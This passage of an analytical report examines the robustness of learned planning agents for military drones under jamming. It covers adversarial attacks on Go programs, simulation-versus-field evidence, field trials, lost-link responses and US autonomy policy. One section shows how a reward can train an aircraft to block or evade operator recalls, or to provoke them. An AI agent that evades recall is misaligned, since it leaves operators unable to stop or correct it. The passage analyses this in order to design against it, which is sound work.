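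Secrecy is a weak defence, though. An opponent who recovers a crashed aircraft may be able to extract the policy, which would give more access than the Go attackers had. An attack developed on one system can also work on another. Without further training, the program trained to beat KataGo won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. One of Wang's co-authors, an expert player, studied records of the attacker's games and then, without computer help, beat a top-ranked KataGo bot run by someone else in more than 90% of games. This is good evidence that people can learn an attack and reuse it elsewhere, but weaker evidence that they could discover one merely by watching, because a program with access to KataGo found this one first.

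An attack that rarely works can still be likely to succeed at least once over many missions. If it works 4% of the time and is tried on each of an aircraft's 50 missions, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.96⁵⁰, or about 87%.

Go is also an unusually favorable setting for the defender. The attacker has a limited set of legal moves, the program is far better than any human, and robust play need not conflict with good play. A survey aircraft has noisier sensors, faces more kinds of interference and must balance caution against coverage. Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will probably be harder to achieve in open-ended settings. That seems right when the opponent has time and a copy of the agent, but the win rates don't measure how often a jammer would defeat a particular aircraft.

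Regular updates force the opponent to keep adapting. In the 2022 experiments, an attack trained against an early version of KataGo transferred poorly to later ones. The attacker that beat the latest version also did badly against a very early one, which suggests that each version has weaknesses of its own. An update can therefore fix one weakness and introduce another. It can also bring back an old weakness if the new training data leaves out earlier attacks. The nine-round program kept beating its former attackers, which Tseng and colleagues attribute to training data that still included games from every previous round. New attackers usually beat older versions of the program too, so aircraft that miss an update remain vulnerable.

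### What a fair test needs

The attacker must train after the developers have frozen the defence. For the survey aircraft, the developers would freeze the policy, its input filters and any rule for switching between policies, then hand everything to a separate team to attack. The filters need to be included because attacks that ignore them, like those in RoAd-RL, may understate the danger.

The testers also need to state what the attacker has access to. One attacking team might get only flight records, another a copy of the agent it can query, and a third the full network, as if from captured hardware. The testers should also state the limits on the size and duration of the interference and on the attacker's computing and practice time. Tseng and colleagues measure robustness partly by the least computing an attacker needs to reach a given success rate. An experiment can only put an upper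 limit on that figure, because a better attack method might need less.

One failed attacker is weak evidence that an agent is robust. In the nine-round experiment, the attackers in rounds five, six and eight did poorly against their targets, which made those versions of the agent appear robust. The ninth attacker then beat all three versions, so the earlier attackers had probably got stuck in training. Testers should therefore train several attackers from different starting points and publish how their success changes with more training. They should also run the same attacks on an undefended agent and measure both agents with no attack, since otherwise they could mistake a weak agent for a robust one.

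Developers should keep some test conditions out of development. If they tune the aircraft's planning agent on jamming and false positions along one coast, the test should include another coast and a kind of interference they never used, such as altered images. Once they use the results to improve the agent, those conditions are no longer new, so the next test needs different ones.

In the nine-round experiment, training the attackers took 18 times as much computing as training the defender. *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* (2025) describes MADRID, a method that uses less computing because it searches for situations where an agent does badly instead of training an attacker. Developers could run a search like that after every update, together with every attack that has worked before, and train new attackers only for major releases.

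## Does robustness learned in simulation carry over to the field?

A policy that beats every attacker in simulation can still fail in the field if the simulator models the jamming, camera or wind inaccurately. The sim-to-real gap is the performance an agent loses when it moves from simulation to the physical world. A small gap in good conditions is a poor guide to performance under jamming, because the simulator may model the aircraft well and the interference badly.

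Suppose the survey aircraft's developers train one policy in normal conditions and another with simulated jamming. Under simulated jamming, the first scores 40 and the second 70, so training with jamming adds 30 points. If the same policies score 35 and 47 under real jamming, it adds 12 points, and 40% of the benefit (12/30) has carried over. Calculating that share requires both policies' scores in the field, which public accounts of military trials almost never include.

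To make more of the robustness learned in simulation carry over to the field, some engineers would build better simulators, while others would test and retrain under real interference as often as they can. Both groups can cite air combat as evidence, since it has the longest public record of learned agents moving from simulation to real aircraft.

### From a simulated dogfight to a real F-16

In 2020 DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, ran the AlphaDogfight Trials to explore whether AI agents could learn basic fighter manoeuvres (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022, *AlphaDogfight Trials*). *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021) describes one entry, which used the same general idea as the two-level drone controllers in the first section. The winning agent, from the company Heron Systems, beat an experienced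 F-16 pilot 5–0, according to Johns Hopkins APL, the laboratory that hosted the final.

The conditions suited the agent. Aviation Week's *DARPA*, an article on the result, notes that both aircraft were open-source models of the F-16 and that the agent had perfect information about its own aircraft and its opponent's. It therefore never faced sensor jamming or position errors. The result is good evidence that reinforcement learning can find strong manoeuvres when nothing is hidden, but it provides no evidence about robustness.

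In December 2022 the agents moved to the X-62A, an F-16 modified to imitate other aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) counts 12 flights in just over two weeks, all against simulated opponents. Ryan Hefron, then the programme manager, reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results", according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DARPA did not say how large the differences were.

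By September 2023 the X-62A was flying against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout and never had to take over during the dogfights. DefenseScoop asked who had won but had received no answer when it published *Pentagon takes AI dogfighting to next level in real-world flight tests* (2024). Frank Kendall, then Secretary of the Air Force, had said of DARPA's work a few months earlier that "the AI wins routinely with the way they structured the test". He didn't specify whether those wins came in flight or in simulation, and he tied them to how the test was structured.

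Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*, reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 flights. This figure covers all flight-critical software and may be largely changes to interfaces and safety limits that had nothing to do with the policies, so it is not a reliable measure of how much the simulator had missed.

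None of these flights tested the agents against interference. James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school during the X-62A flights and later managed DARPA's follow-on programme, told Aerospace America in July 2026 that the X-62A's agents had "perfect" information and worked with simulations instead of live sensors. So the flights apparently showed that learned manoeuvres work under real aerodynamics, but they didn't test whether the agents could cope with bad information.

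### What the AIR programme adds

The follow-on programme, AIR (Artificial Intelligence Reinforcements), uses ordinary F-16s fitted with a kit called VENOM, which lets an agent fly the jet without changing the jet's original software. AFMC's *VENOM program progresses to piloted flights, autonomy tests* dates the first safety flights to June 2026 and the first flights under an agent's control to July. On the first agent-controlled flight, a test pilot took off, handed control to the agent and took it back to land.

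Valpiani called the change of aircraft "a sea change". The agents now have to use the same sensors and communications as the rest of the fleet, and they make decisions with the same gaps in their knowledge as a human pilot. The plan resembles a pilot's training, starting with dogfights, then one aircraft against one at growing distances, then two against two and four against four. According to Aerospace America, the agents will also face electronic warfare "at some point", with simulated weapons.

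AIR also aims to change how the agents train. According to DARPA's *AIR*, the programme is building models that include uncertain knowledge of both sides and the effects of deception, and that improve automatically as data accumulate. An agent trained in such a model would be prepared for degraded information, unlike the X-62A's agents. In announcing the July flights, DARPA (2026) quoted Valpiani as saying that "many hard questions remain" about how combat AI will perform, and how far people can trust it, in the confusion of war.

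News since July has been about flying more aircraft together and fighting at longer range. Patrick Highland, who succeeded Valpiani, described a plan to move from single aircraft to groups in Shephard's *AI-controlled F-16s advance towards autonomous multi-aircraft operations in US*. In September, Aviation Week's *DARPA Prepares To Tackle Next CCA Autonomy Challenge* described close-range mock dogfights as routine and combat beyond visual range as the next step. There are no public results yet from AIR flights under electronic warfare. For now the programme is a promising way to get evidence about robustness, but its first flights shouldn't count as such evidence.

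### Why some engineers want real interference

Engineers can only simulate the faults they have thought of. Real jamming affects the receiver, position estimator, planner, radio and operator at once, and failures may come from how these interact. A scripted demonstration can miss such failures completely. Aviation Week's *Autonomy Software Evolves From Military Platforms To Missions* describes a demonstration in Texas by the defence company Anduril, in which four jet drones divided a patrol among themselves and the remaining three covered the gap when an operator sent one away. Asked what would happen if the drones lost contact with each other, Anduril replied that every such possibility would need further software development.

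Two attack drones performed poorly under real jamming in a four-day trial in Alaska in June 2025. The Defense Innovation Unit, the Pentagon office that buys commercial technology, had invited companies to fly small long-range attack drones while soldiers jammed their signals. Albon (2025) watched two of the drones and reported on them in *Jammed and confused*. On the second day, one repeatedly failed to find its target under jamming and crashed into a hill, although its navigation system was designed to work without satellites. The other flew past its target, hit the ground and burned. Both came closer to their targets by the end of the trial.

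C4ISRNET, a military technology news site, reports that most of the companies at the event had never flown their systems outside a laboratory. It attributes their early trouble partly to jamming and partly to immature technology. Trent Emeneker, who helped run the trial, said it was too early to separate the effects of jamming from those of software bugs. This seriously limits the evidence, because a planner that chose a bad route, a camera that missed a landmark and a bug in the autopilot can all cause the same crash. Neither article describes how the companies had trained their planning software, or whether they had trained it at all.

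Emeneker concluded that engineers should work alongside troops and test in the field "all the time". The best evidence for this approach is how quickly it lets a team update an agent. According to AFRL, the X-62A team could fly an agent, update it from the flight data and fly the new version within hours. An independent safety system made this possible, because the team didn't have to reassess the aircraft's airworthiness after every update. Hobbs and colleagues claim this advantage for runtime safeguards. However, the X-62A also had a pilot ready to switch the agent off, and nobody can do that for an uncrewed aircraft whose radio is jammed.

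Two Ukrainian firms with contracts under the same project as the drones in Alaska tested in Ukraine, where their aircraft were already flying in the war. One had met its contract's test requirements by July 2025. The other had not begun its tests because a Russian attack had destroyed its factory. The first firm's success fits the view that constant exposure to real jamming produces better systems. But Albon doesn't report whether it faced the same tests as the American companies, and a firm supplying a war has other advantages, such as daily complaints from its users.

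Russia has a similar arrangement. CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* describes private drone schools where operators test new equipment at length and report directly to its engineers. The schools refine hardware and tactics faster than state institutions do. In this account, people do most of the learning, changing a part or a procedure when the old one stops working. The account supports rapid field testing in general but gives little evidence on whether a neural network should be retrained every week.

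### Why others would rather improve the simulator

Testers can repeat a simulated flight exactly, which they can't do with a real one. In King's *Autonomous F-16 program advances with modifications, simulations*, Trent McMullen, an Air Force officer on the VENOM project, explains that testers can run one scenario 1,000 times and study how the agent's decisions vary. If a policy fails on 5% of flights, 1,000 runs will produce about 50 failures to examine. In 20 real flights, there is a 36% chance of no failures at all (0.95²⁰), so testers might not discover the problem.

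In *ML Prediction Models to Identify Novel Beyond Visual Range Tactics*, Li and Castor (2026) recorded 53 measurements, such as the distance between aircraft and their speed, from simulated two-against-two engagements flown by AIR agents. One model trained on these records correctly predicted the winner 87.8% of the time after a minute, and another reached 91.7% overall. Engineers could use such predictions to find runs where an agent lost from a strong position. But the models predict who wins in the simulator, so they can be just as accurate when an overly good simulated radar makes a side win that would lose in the field.

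Field tests can be unrealistic too. The soldiers in Alaska had jamming equipment that was more than 20 years old, built for Iraq and Afghanistan, and on the first day it had less effect than the organisers wanted. Results improved on the second day, partly because the tests moved from jamming control links, for which the equipment was poorly suited, to jamming satellite navigation. A 2021 report by the US National Academies, cited by C4ISRNET, found that most military tests use old threat systems. A good simulation of a modern jammer may therefore prepare an agent better than a field test against an old one.

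Access to test sites is the more practical obstacle. Jamming can disrupt airliners and nearby towns, so American testers need approval under Defense Department rules and from the civil aviation and communications regulators. Many military ranges have no equipment for electronic warfare tests, and large programmes fill the best ones. Emeneker began scouting locations a year ahead and put Ukraine first, but official approval looked unlikely. Other countries had restrictions like those in the United States. Alaska was remote enough, and its long summer days allowed testing from early morning into the evening. The Defense Innovation Unit has since set up a group to look for more sites and simpler rules. Until it succeeds, a small company that wants to test continually will have to do most of its testing in simulation.

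Extra runs can't correct a wrong simulator. If the real failure rate is 20% and the simulator's is 5%, a million runs will only estimate the 5% more precisely. Domain randomisation covers only the properties that the developer thought to vary.

Supporters of simulation reasonably suggest using real flights to check and correct the simulator. AFRL notes that the X-62A's flights generate data for improving the vehicle models as well as the agents. Suppose the survey aircraft's simulator assumes that GNSS outages last 30 seconds, but ten flights through a jammed area record outages of about four minutes. The developers can correct the simulator and then train on thousands of four-minute outages in different winds, at different battery levels and on different parts of the coast. Ten flights are far too few to train a policy directly, but they may be enough to reveal a wrong assumption. I expect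 most of the value of scarce range time to come from correcting simulators in this way, unless the interference changes faster than developers can update them.

### Ground vehicles under attack in South Australia

Judging by its design, the most relevant official trial was TORVICE, which AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States, held in late 2023 at the Cultana Training Area in South Australia. Unarmed British and American robotic ground vehicles carried out missions while Australian scientists attacked them with electronic warfare, lasers and interference with their navigation and timing.

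Each government published an account of the trial. Dstl's *AUKUS trial advances AI and autonomy collaboration*, from the British defence laboratory, mentions many missions, including route reconnaissance. The Australian Department of Defence (2024) adds that the trial tested whether vehicles could complete their missions and keep their network connected. U.S. Indo-Pacific Command's *AUKUS Defense Scientists Test Robotic Vehicles* (2024) describes the purpose as finding and fixing vulnerabilities.

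None of the accounts answers these questions. They give no completion rate with or without attack, no comparison between the three kinds of attack, and no list of the vulnerabilities that the scientists found. They also don't explain how the developers trained the vehicles' planning software. The Australian account calls the trial a success, but only in the sense that three countries combined their technology and ran the test. Secrecy is an understandable reason to leave out these details, since an opponent could use failure rates to choose an attack. Without them, though, outsiders can't use TORVICE as evidence for or against any training method.

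The British Army's *Strength in swarms* reports a clearer result from a later exercise with drone swarms from the same three countries. The main achievement it describes is a system that let the swarms share data instantly. That result doesn't show what the swarms do when links fail, which is what a team's robustness depends on.

### Landing on a ship without satellite navigation

In October 2026 the US Navy announced that a drone had flown mission tasks and landed on a moving ship without GPS or a pilot's control. According to the announcement in Seapower Magazine, *Navy Flies Drones Without GPS, Lands Autonomously on Moving Ships* (2026), the drone's camera recognises the ship's shape and other visual cues, which guide the approach. Motion sensors help track the drone's movement, and the guidance software predicts the rise and fall of the deck so that the drone can touch down gently.

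The Navy dealt with the loss of GNSS by replacing the missing information. The announcement doesn't mention training a planner to cope with jamming, and the method doesn't require it. If the position estimate stays accurate, the planner can keep working normally. This supports the view, raised earlier about flights over open terrain, that improving the position estimate can help more than making the planner more robust.

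The Navy did not say how many flights, landings or failures there were. It also did not say whether someone jammed the drone's GNSS or the crew switched it off. Switching it off would be an easier test, because a receiver that is off can't give the estimator false positions. A ship is also a convenient landmark. A camera that recognises ships would be little help on the survey aircraft's short route, which crosses open water with nothing in view. The Navy describes the software as ready for operational testing, which should show how well the method works in other conditions.

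### How much planning software does in Ukraine

Jamming happens daily in Ukraine, but the public evidence from there mostly concerns software other than planning agents. Valle (2026), in *Jamming tvinger frem KI-droner i Ukraina*, an article in a Norwegian engineering weekly, reported in June that people still fly the drones by hand. Neural networks recognise objects and steer the last part of the flight, when the pilot is most likely to lose the link.

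That division of work is a response to lost communications. It limits how long the aircraft must act alone and leaves the choice of route and task to a person. Valle adds that full autonomy may be technically possible but is hardly desirable militarily. The limited use of planning agents is therefore weak evidence that they would fail. But because they have been used so little, the war in Ukraine, the largest real test of drones under jamming, has produced little public information about learned planners. Anyone who claims that a planner is "proven in Ukraine" needs to specify which part of the system was proven there.

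### Learning from the war's data

Ukraine is also a source of training data. The American company Enabled Intelligence has added more than 500,000 hours of drone footage from the war to its training platform, according to TechRadar's *'Half a million hours of Ukraine conflict drone footage'*. The footage includes smoke, dust, bad weather and damaged buildings, which simulators often render poorly. The company has labelled it to train software that detects objects and classifies vehicles.

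A perception model can learn a great deal from such pictures, but a planner needs a record of what the aircraft's sensors reported, which action followed and how the mission ended. Even a complete record shows only the result of the route the pilot took, while a simulator can also run the route the pilot rejected.

Recordings can also leave out the worst conditions. Suppose an opponent jams 50 of 100 survey flights, and on 40 of those the jamming also cuts the video link, so no recording survives. The archive then holds 60 flights, 10 of them jammed. A developer who estimates p from the archive gets about 17%, well below the break-even rate of 29%, and trains the aircraft to take the short route. At the true rate of 50%, that choice is worse by 15 points a flight. Recording on board would fill the gap for aircraft that return.

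Many armed forces can't gather their recordings in one place anyway, because the files are secret or too large to send. Federated learning is a way round this. Each site trains a copy of the same network on its own data and sends back only the network's adjusted numbers. A central computer then combines them, usually as a weighted average:

w = (n₁/n)w₁ + (n₂/n)w₂ + …

where w₁ is the network from site 1, n₁ is the number of examples at that site and n is the total. The sites receive the combined network w and repeat the process. Defence Blog's *Sweden and France make AI that learns itself in combat* reports on a partnership between the Swedish company Scaleout and the French company AI Verse that joins this method to computer-generated images. The aim is to keep improving recognition software in the field while moving less raw data between sites.

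The partnership deals with perception, and the article announces it without reporting a measured gain. Developers who used the method for planners would need to choose the averaging weights carefully. If bases were weighted by number of flights, one with 900 undisturbed flights would contribute 90% of the average and one with 100 jammed flights only 10%, so the combined policy might lose most of what the second base's policy had learned about jamming. Giving the second base more weight would help, but the developers would then be choosing p again. The sites also need a working link from time to time, which is hardest to arrange for the units whose data would be most useful.

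Frequent retraining requires more testing as well as more computing, because developers must test every new version against the old attacks again. Updating within hours is valuable if they can finish those tests before the next mission. If they can't, they will discover only during the mission any faults that the update introduced.

### The trial that is missing

Nobody appears to have published a field trial that compares the same planner with and without training for degraded conditions. The closest experiments tested other kinds of software. Ferede and colleagues flew racing drones whose policies differed only in how much the simulator varied during training, but these policies were flight controllers with accurate position data. Shikada and colleagues tested a real two-armed robot with and without training for loss of vision, but it had no routes to plan and no opponent.

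An unarmed survey aircraft would be enough to supply the missing evidence. The developers would train two policies with the same network, reward and number of simulated flights, one in normal conditions and one with jamming, false positions and lost messages. They would keep everything else on board the same, including the position estimator and any runtime safeguards. Otherwise, an improvement due to a better camera, for example, could be mistaken for an effect of the training.

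Both policies would then fly the same surveys on an approved range, with and without interference, in random order so that a change in the weather doesn't favour either one. The people running the interference shouldn't know which policy is flying, and at least one kind of interference should not have appeared in training. Equipment that the interference can't reach, such as tracking cameras on the ground, has to record the aircraft's true position, because an aircraft with a false position may survey the wrong beach and report no error. Before the first flight, the developers would run the same surveys in the simulator and publish the results as a prediction.

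The table continues the example from the start of the section, with invented returns for clear conditions added.

| Policy | Simulator, clear | Simulator, jammed | Field, clear | Field, jammed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 95 | 40 | 90 | 35 |
| Training with interference | 90 | 70 | 86 | 47 |

In clear conditions, both policies lose only 4 or 5 points when they move from the simulator to the field, so a developer who tested only in those conditions would conclude that the simulator was accurate. Under jamming, the robust policy loses 23 points. In the simulator, the extra training adds 30 points on a jammed flight and subtracts 5 on a clear one, so it improves average performance when more than 5/35 of flights, or about 14%, are jammed. In the field it adds 12 and subtracts 4, which raises the threshold to 4/16, or 25%. An air force that expected jamming on one flight in five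 would choose the wrong policy if it relied on the simulator.

The same trial could address the dispute over simulation and field testing. Halfway through, the developers would make two copies of the robust policy. They would retrain one on the recorded flights and the other, with the same amount of computing, in a simulator corrected using those recordings. They would then test both copies against interference that was new to both. If the first copy outperformed the second only against the kinds of jamming in the recordings, it would have learned little beyond those recordings.

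Such a trial needs more flights than most demonstrations include. With the usual statistical standards (a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real difference), the number of flights for each policy in each condition is roughly

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where p₁ and p₂ are here the two policies' success rates. To tell 60% from 80% takes about 79 flights each, or 316 for two policies in two conditions. To tell 70% from 80% takes about 290 each. Jiang's results, in which a new set of random seeds doubled a team's success rate, suggest that the developers should also train several copies of each policy and divide the flights among them.

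Hundreds of flights are realistic for a small drone but not for a fighter. The X-62A's dogfighting programme made 21 in ten months. AIR could still contribute, because DARPA intends to test several agents on the same VENOM aircraft. If two of them differed only in whether they had trained with degraded information, DARPA could compare them during the electronic warfare flights at little extra cost. A handful of flights would be too few to measure the size of the benefit, but could show whether the simulator's prediction was badly wrong.

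## Does better training justify acting without a human link?

If the aircraft trained with interference completed far more surveys under jamming than the ordinary one in such a trial, its developers would know that it can continue without an operator, but not whether it should. Training for lost communications prepares an aircraft to act when nobody can correct it or call it back, and the better the training works, the more the aircraft will do during that time.

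### The case for letting the aircraft continue

Opponents will jam links, and many missions can't wait for the jamming to end. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) describes a common belief that lethal autonomous weapons, which find and attack targets without manual control, would work where poor communications stop traditional systems. *AI-Against-AI Conflict in Distributed Tactical Autonomy* (Imani and Lan, 2026) notes that teams of uncrewed aircraft must repeatedly replan and hand over tasks without reliable contact with their commanders. Interest in such systems is growing. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon plans to bring its scattered drone efforts under a new Autonomous Warfare Command, which should begin operating by October 2027.

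A system that stops when it loses its link is also easy to defeat. If the survey aircraft turns for home whenever its link has been down for a minute, an opponent can end every flight with a minute of jamming, without deceiving or damaging the aircraft.

A procedure that developers have tested thousands of times may also be safer than a command that an operator improvises over a failing link. The operator may be working from a position that is three minutes old, and an aircraft flying at 20 metres per second travels 3.6 kilometres in that time.

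These are good reasons for the aircraft to continue a task, but weaker reasons to let it make new decisions. A minute of jamming achieves little against an aircraft that finishes the survey its operator approved. Developers can also test an approved route more thoroughly than all the routes a policy might generate.

### What a good test score leaves open

An armed system must do more than complete its missions. The law of war requires attackers to distinguish military targets from civilians, and forbids attacks in which the expected harm to civilians would be excessive compared with the expected military advantage. There is no agreed formula for weighing that harm against that advantage. A developer who trains an agent to make such decisions has to choose numbers for both, and a high return then shows only that the agent has learned to act on those numbers.

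Skill can also fail to carry over to new places, as it did for one of Çetinkaya and colleagues' wildfire coordinators. Legal judgement depends on more context than firefighting tactics do, so a good record in familiar conditions is weak evidence of lawful judgement in unfamiliar ones. Supporters of delegation can fairly reply that people also make unlawful decisions, especially when tired or afraid. That is a reason to compare the agent with people in the same situations, and mission scores don't provide that comparison.

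Imani and Lan add a problem specific to teams. If an opponent delays one message during a handover, two survey aircraft can each have the other recorded as covering the northern strip. Neither raises an alarm, because each is working correctly given its own information. An operator with a working link might notice the gap. Imani and Lan argue that robustness to noise and faults doesn't protect a team from this kind of manipulation, but their paper contains no experiments, so the size of the risk is unknown.

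In its May 2021 position on autonomous weapons, the International Committee of the Red Cross, which promotes the law of war, called on states to prohibit those that target people and those whose effects people can't sufficiently understand, predict and explain. For other autonomous weapons, it recommended limits on targets, duration, area and scale, along with human supervision that allows people to intervene and deactivate the weapon in time.

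The Red Cross test concerns effects, so a high success rate doesn't satisfy it. An agent that succeeds on 95% of missions is still unpredictable if nobody can tell what it will do on the other 5%. Robust training could help, since an agent that acts much the same with and without interference is easier to predict. Frequent retraining makes prediction harder, because each update can change what the agent does. Random choices need not make an agent too unpredictable for its operator. In the corridor game, the aircraft's operator knows that it will use one of two approved corridors, even though the opponent can't predict its route.

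### Four responses to a lost link

An aircraft that loses contact can return to base, hold its position, finish a task that a person approved beforehand, or act on new decisions of its own.

Returning home when the link is lost keeps unsupervised time short, and the operator knows where to expect the aircraft. But it also lets an adversary end the mission just by jamming the link, and the aircraft has to navigate home when GNSS may have failed too.

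Holding gives the link time to recover, so it makes sense if most outages are short. But it uses up battery, and a fixed-wing aircraft has to circle in a place an opponent may be able to predict. If the jamming continues, holding only delays the choice between the other responses.

Finishing a pre-approved task preserves most of the mission's value, and a person has already decided where the aircraft may go. But the approval may be out of date. If a rescue helicopter has since entered the bay, the operator can't tell the aircraft to keep away.

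Letting the agent make new decisions allows the most adaptation. The survey aircraft might detect an oil slick outside its assigned area and go to photograph it. But nobody would have approved the new route, and the operator would no longer know where to look for the aircraft.

Developers can combine these responses. The aircraft could hold for five minutes, then finish the approved strips within a set area, then return home by a fixed time.

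### How the reward chooses the response

Reinforcement learning trains an agent towards whichever response earns the highest average return in the simulator. The table gives invented rewards for the survey aircraft's possible responses to losing its link halfway through a flight. The last column covers flights on which the operator wants the aircraft back but can't contact it.

| Response | Operator content | Operator wants it back |
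|---|---|---|
| Return | 0 | 0 |
| Hold, then return | 10 | −20 |
| Finish the approved survey | 40 | −160 |
| Make a new plan | 50 | −450 |

The penalty for a new plan is the largest because other people can clear the airspace around a route only if they know it.

Let r be the share of lost-link flights on which the operator wants the aircraft back. The average rewards are 0 for returning, 10 − 30r for holding, 40 − 200r for finishing the survey and 50 − 500r for making a new plan. Making a new plan is best when r is below about 3%, finishing the survey between 3% and 18%, holding between 18% and 33%, and returning above that.

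If a simulator removes messages but never includes an operator who wants to send a recall, r = 0 and the aircraft is trained to make new plans. Communications dropout has this effect unless developers add recalls that fail to arrive. Leaving those recalls out makes the aircraft more independent, even if the developers never chose that.

The timing of the penalty matters too. If the aircraft makes one decision a second with γ = 0.99, a penalty applied ten minutes after the decision that led to it is discounted to 0.99⁶⁰⁰, or about 0.2%, of its size, so the 450-point penalty would count as about one point. Applying it as soon as the aircraft leaves its approved area avoids this.

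Developers can also use an action filter outside the policy to block new plans, but they should still correct the reward in case the filter fails.

### Recall and stopping as training goals

Recalls that do arrive during training can also teach an aircraft to avoid them. Suppose a full survey earns 100 points, and on one training flight in ten the operator recalls the aircraft halfway, so it loses the remaining 50. The average return is 95. A slightly longer route behind a headland loses 2 points but blocks the radio, so no recall gets through and the average is 98. Training will therefore favour the headland route, even though the aircraft earns no points for avoiding its operator.

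One correction is to give an aircraft that turns back promptly the 50 points it would otherwise have earned. The open route then averages 100 and the headland 98. Giving much more than that would reward the aircraft for provoking recalls. If a recall earned 60 points, for instance, the aircraft would score higher by drifting towards a busy flight path until the operator called it back.

Resistance to interference can make recall slower. Suppose the operator repeats a recall every second while jamming blocks 80% of messages. An aircraft that obeys the first recall it receives does so after 5 seconds on average, having flown 100 metres. An aircraft that guards against false messages by waiting for three in a row will take

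(1 − 0.2³) / (0.8 × 0.2³) = 155 seconds

on average, and will fly about 3 kilometres in that time. With no jamming, the same rule adds only 2 seconds, so a test on a clear link would miss the problem.

Learned message checkers could cause longer delays. Hu and colleagues' defence discards messages that differ too much from what the agent expected, so it may discard a genuine recall, which is often unexpected. A digital signature protects better because it proves who sent the message, so the aircraft can safely act on a single signed recall. Developers should not filter recalls by how likely they seem.

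A signature doesn't help if no message arrives. The operator can instead give the aircraft permission that expires, say after ten minutes, unless a new signal renews it. When the permission runs out, the aircraft goes home. With a longer permission, an enemy has to keep jamming for longer to send the aircraft home, but the operator may also be unable to stop a mistake for longer. Better training doesn't remove that conflict, but it can make mistakes rarer, which may justify a longer permission for tasks where a mistake does little harm.

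Developers therefore need to test recall as thoroughly as they test mission success. This means sending recalls at random moments, including during jamming and just after false recalls, and recording how many the aircraft obeys, how long it takes to respond and how far it travels first. They should run the same test on the policy with ordinary training. If the robust policy completes more surveys but turns back two minutes later than the ordinary one, the people who approve its use need to know both results. A field trial of jammed surveys could include these tests at little extra cost.

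### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The main American policy is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It excludes unarmed platforms, so it wouldn't apply to the survey aircraft. Designers of armed systems must let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force.

According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), that requirement means a person must assess the situation and decide to deploy the weapon, which can then operate autonomously. It doesn't require a human in the loop, which usually means a person selecting the targets. Yet a defence official described the directive as keeping a human operator in the loop, according to NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*. The directive's text supports the Congressional Research Service's reading, because it defines an autonomous weapon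 as one that can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator, and sets out how officials can approve such weapons. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that the directive doesn't specify what an appropriate level of judgement is or who decides.

Under the directive's testing rules, tests must give sufficient confidence that a system works as expected in realistic conditions against adversaries who adapt and take countermeasures. The system must also complete an engagement within the time and area its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the engagement or obtain more input from an operator. When jamming has cut the link, no operator can provide that input, so the directive already requires the system to end the engagement. Developers therefore have to train and test this behaviour under jamming.

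The Department of Defense lists lost communications, jamming and spoofing among the causes of failure. It also says that minimising failures doesn't mean never engaging targets, so the policy allows some risk to complete missions.

The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required developers to design semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms so that, if communications failed, the weapons would not select and attack targets that no authorised operator had chosen. The 2023 version no longer states this rule, but it still defines semi-autonomous weapons as ones meant to engage only targets that an operator has selected, so much of the limit survives. A weapon that selects its own targets counts as autonomous, and most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can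 waive that review in urgent cases.

Retraining can require another review by the officials. An approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, operating environment or expected countermeasures change so much that the earlier approval no longer covers it. Smaller changes still require tests to confirm that critical safety features work as well as before. A developer can retrain weekly under these rules, but has to repeat the recall and stopping tests each time.

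### The revision ordered in 2026

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated 5 June, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered yearly reviews after that. No revised text appears to be public as of early December, so the 2023 version remains the best guide to the policy. By law, the Pentagon must notify the defence committees in Congress of any change within 30 days, so Congress may learn of a revision before the public does.

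The memorandum defines two qualities that are easy to confuse when arguing for delegation. Robustness is the ability to maintain performance in varied circumstances, including outside the intended conditions. Controllability is the ability to monitor a system and take corrective action. A jammed aircraft that finishes its survey perfectly is robust, but nobody can monitor or correct it until the link returns. The memorandum requires both qualities but gives no guidance on what a commander should do when jamming forces a choice between them.

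Gallego (2026), a Democratic senator from Arizona, wrote to the Defense Secretary a week after the memorandum to question the pace of the rewrite. DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026) reports that he warned weaker safeguards could lead to attacks on friendly forces or civilians. An adversary might provoke such an incident by manipulating a system that the Pentagon had fielded too quickly. This is a stronger objection than the general risk of malfunction, because an opponent can look for conditions that testers had no time to cover. Just Security, a law and policy journal, argued in July that the directive needs tighter definitions instead of an overhaul, because people use terms such as "semi-autonomous" and "operator-supervised" interchangeably.

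Senator Adam Schiff's proposed *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026* would set design and safety rules for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, and Senator Mark Kelly's *S. 4682* (2026) would set requirements for human judgement. A Senate panel has approved a framework that calls for human supervision, ways to intervene or terminate, and fail-safe mechanisms for manual control, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Manual control of an uncrewed aircraft needs a link, so such a rule would protect people more reliably if it also specified what the aircraft must do once the link is lost.

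Written rules only help if projects follow them. In October, Eisner (2026) reported in *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* that a congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects don't always follow the department's own AI guidelines.

### Could general-purpose models supply the judgement?

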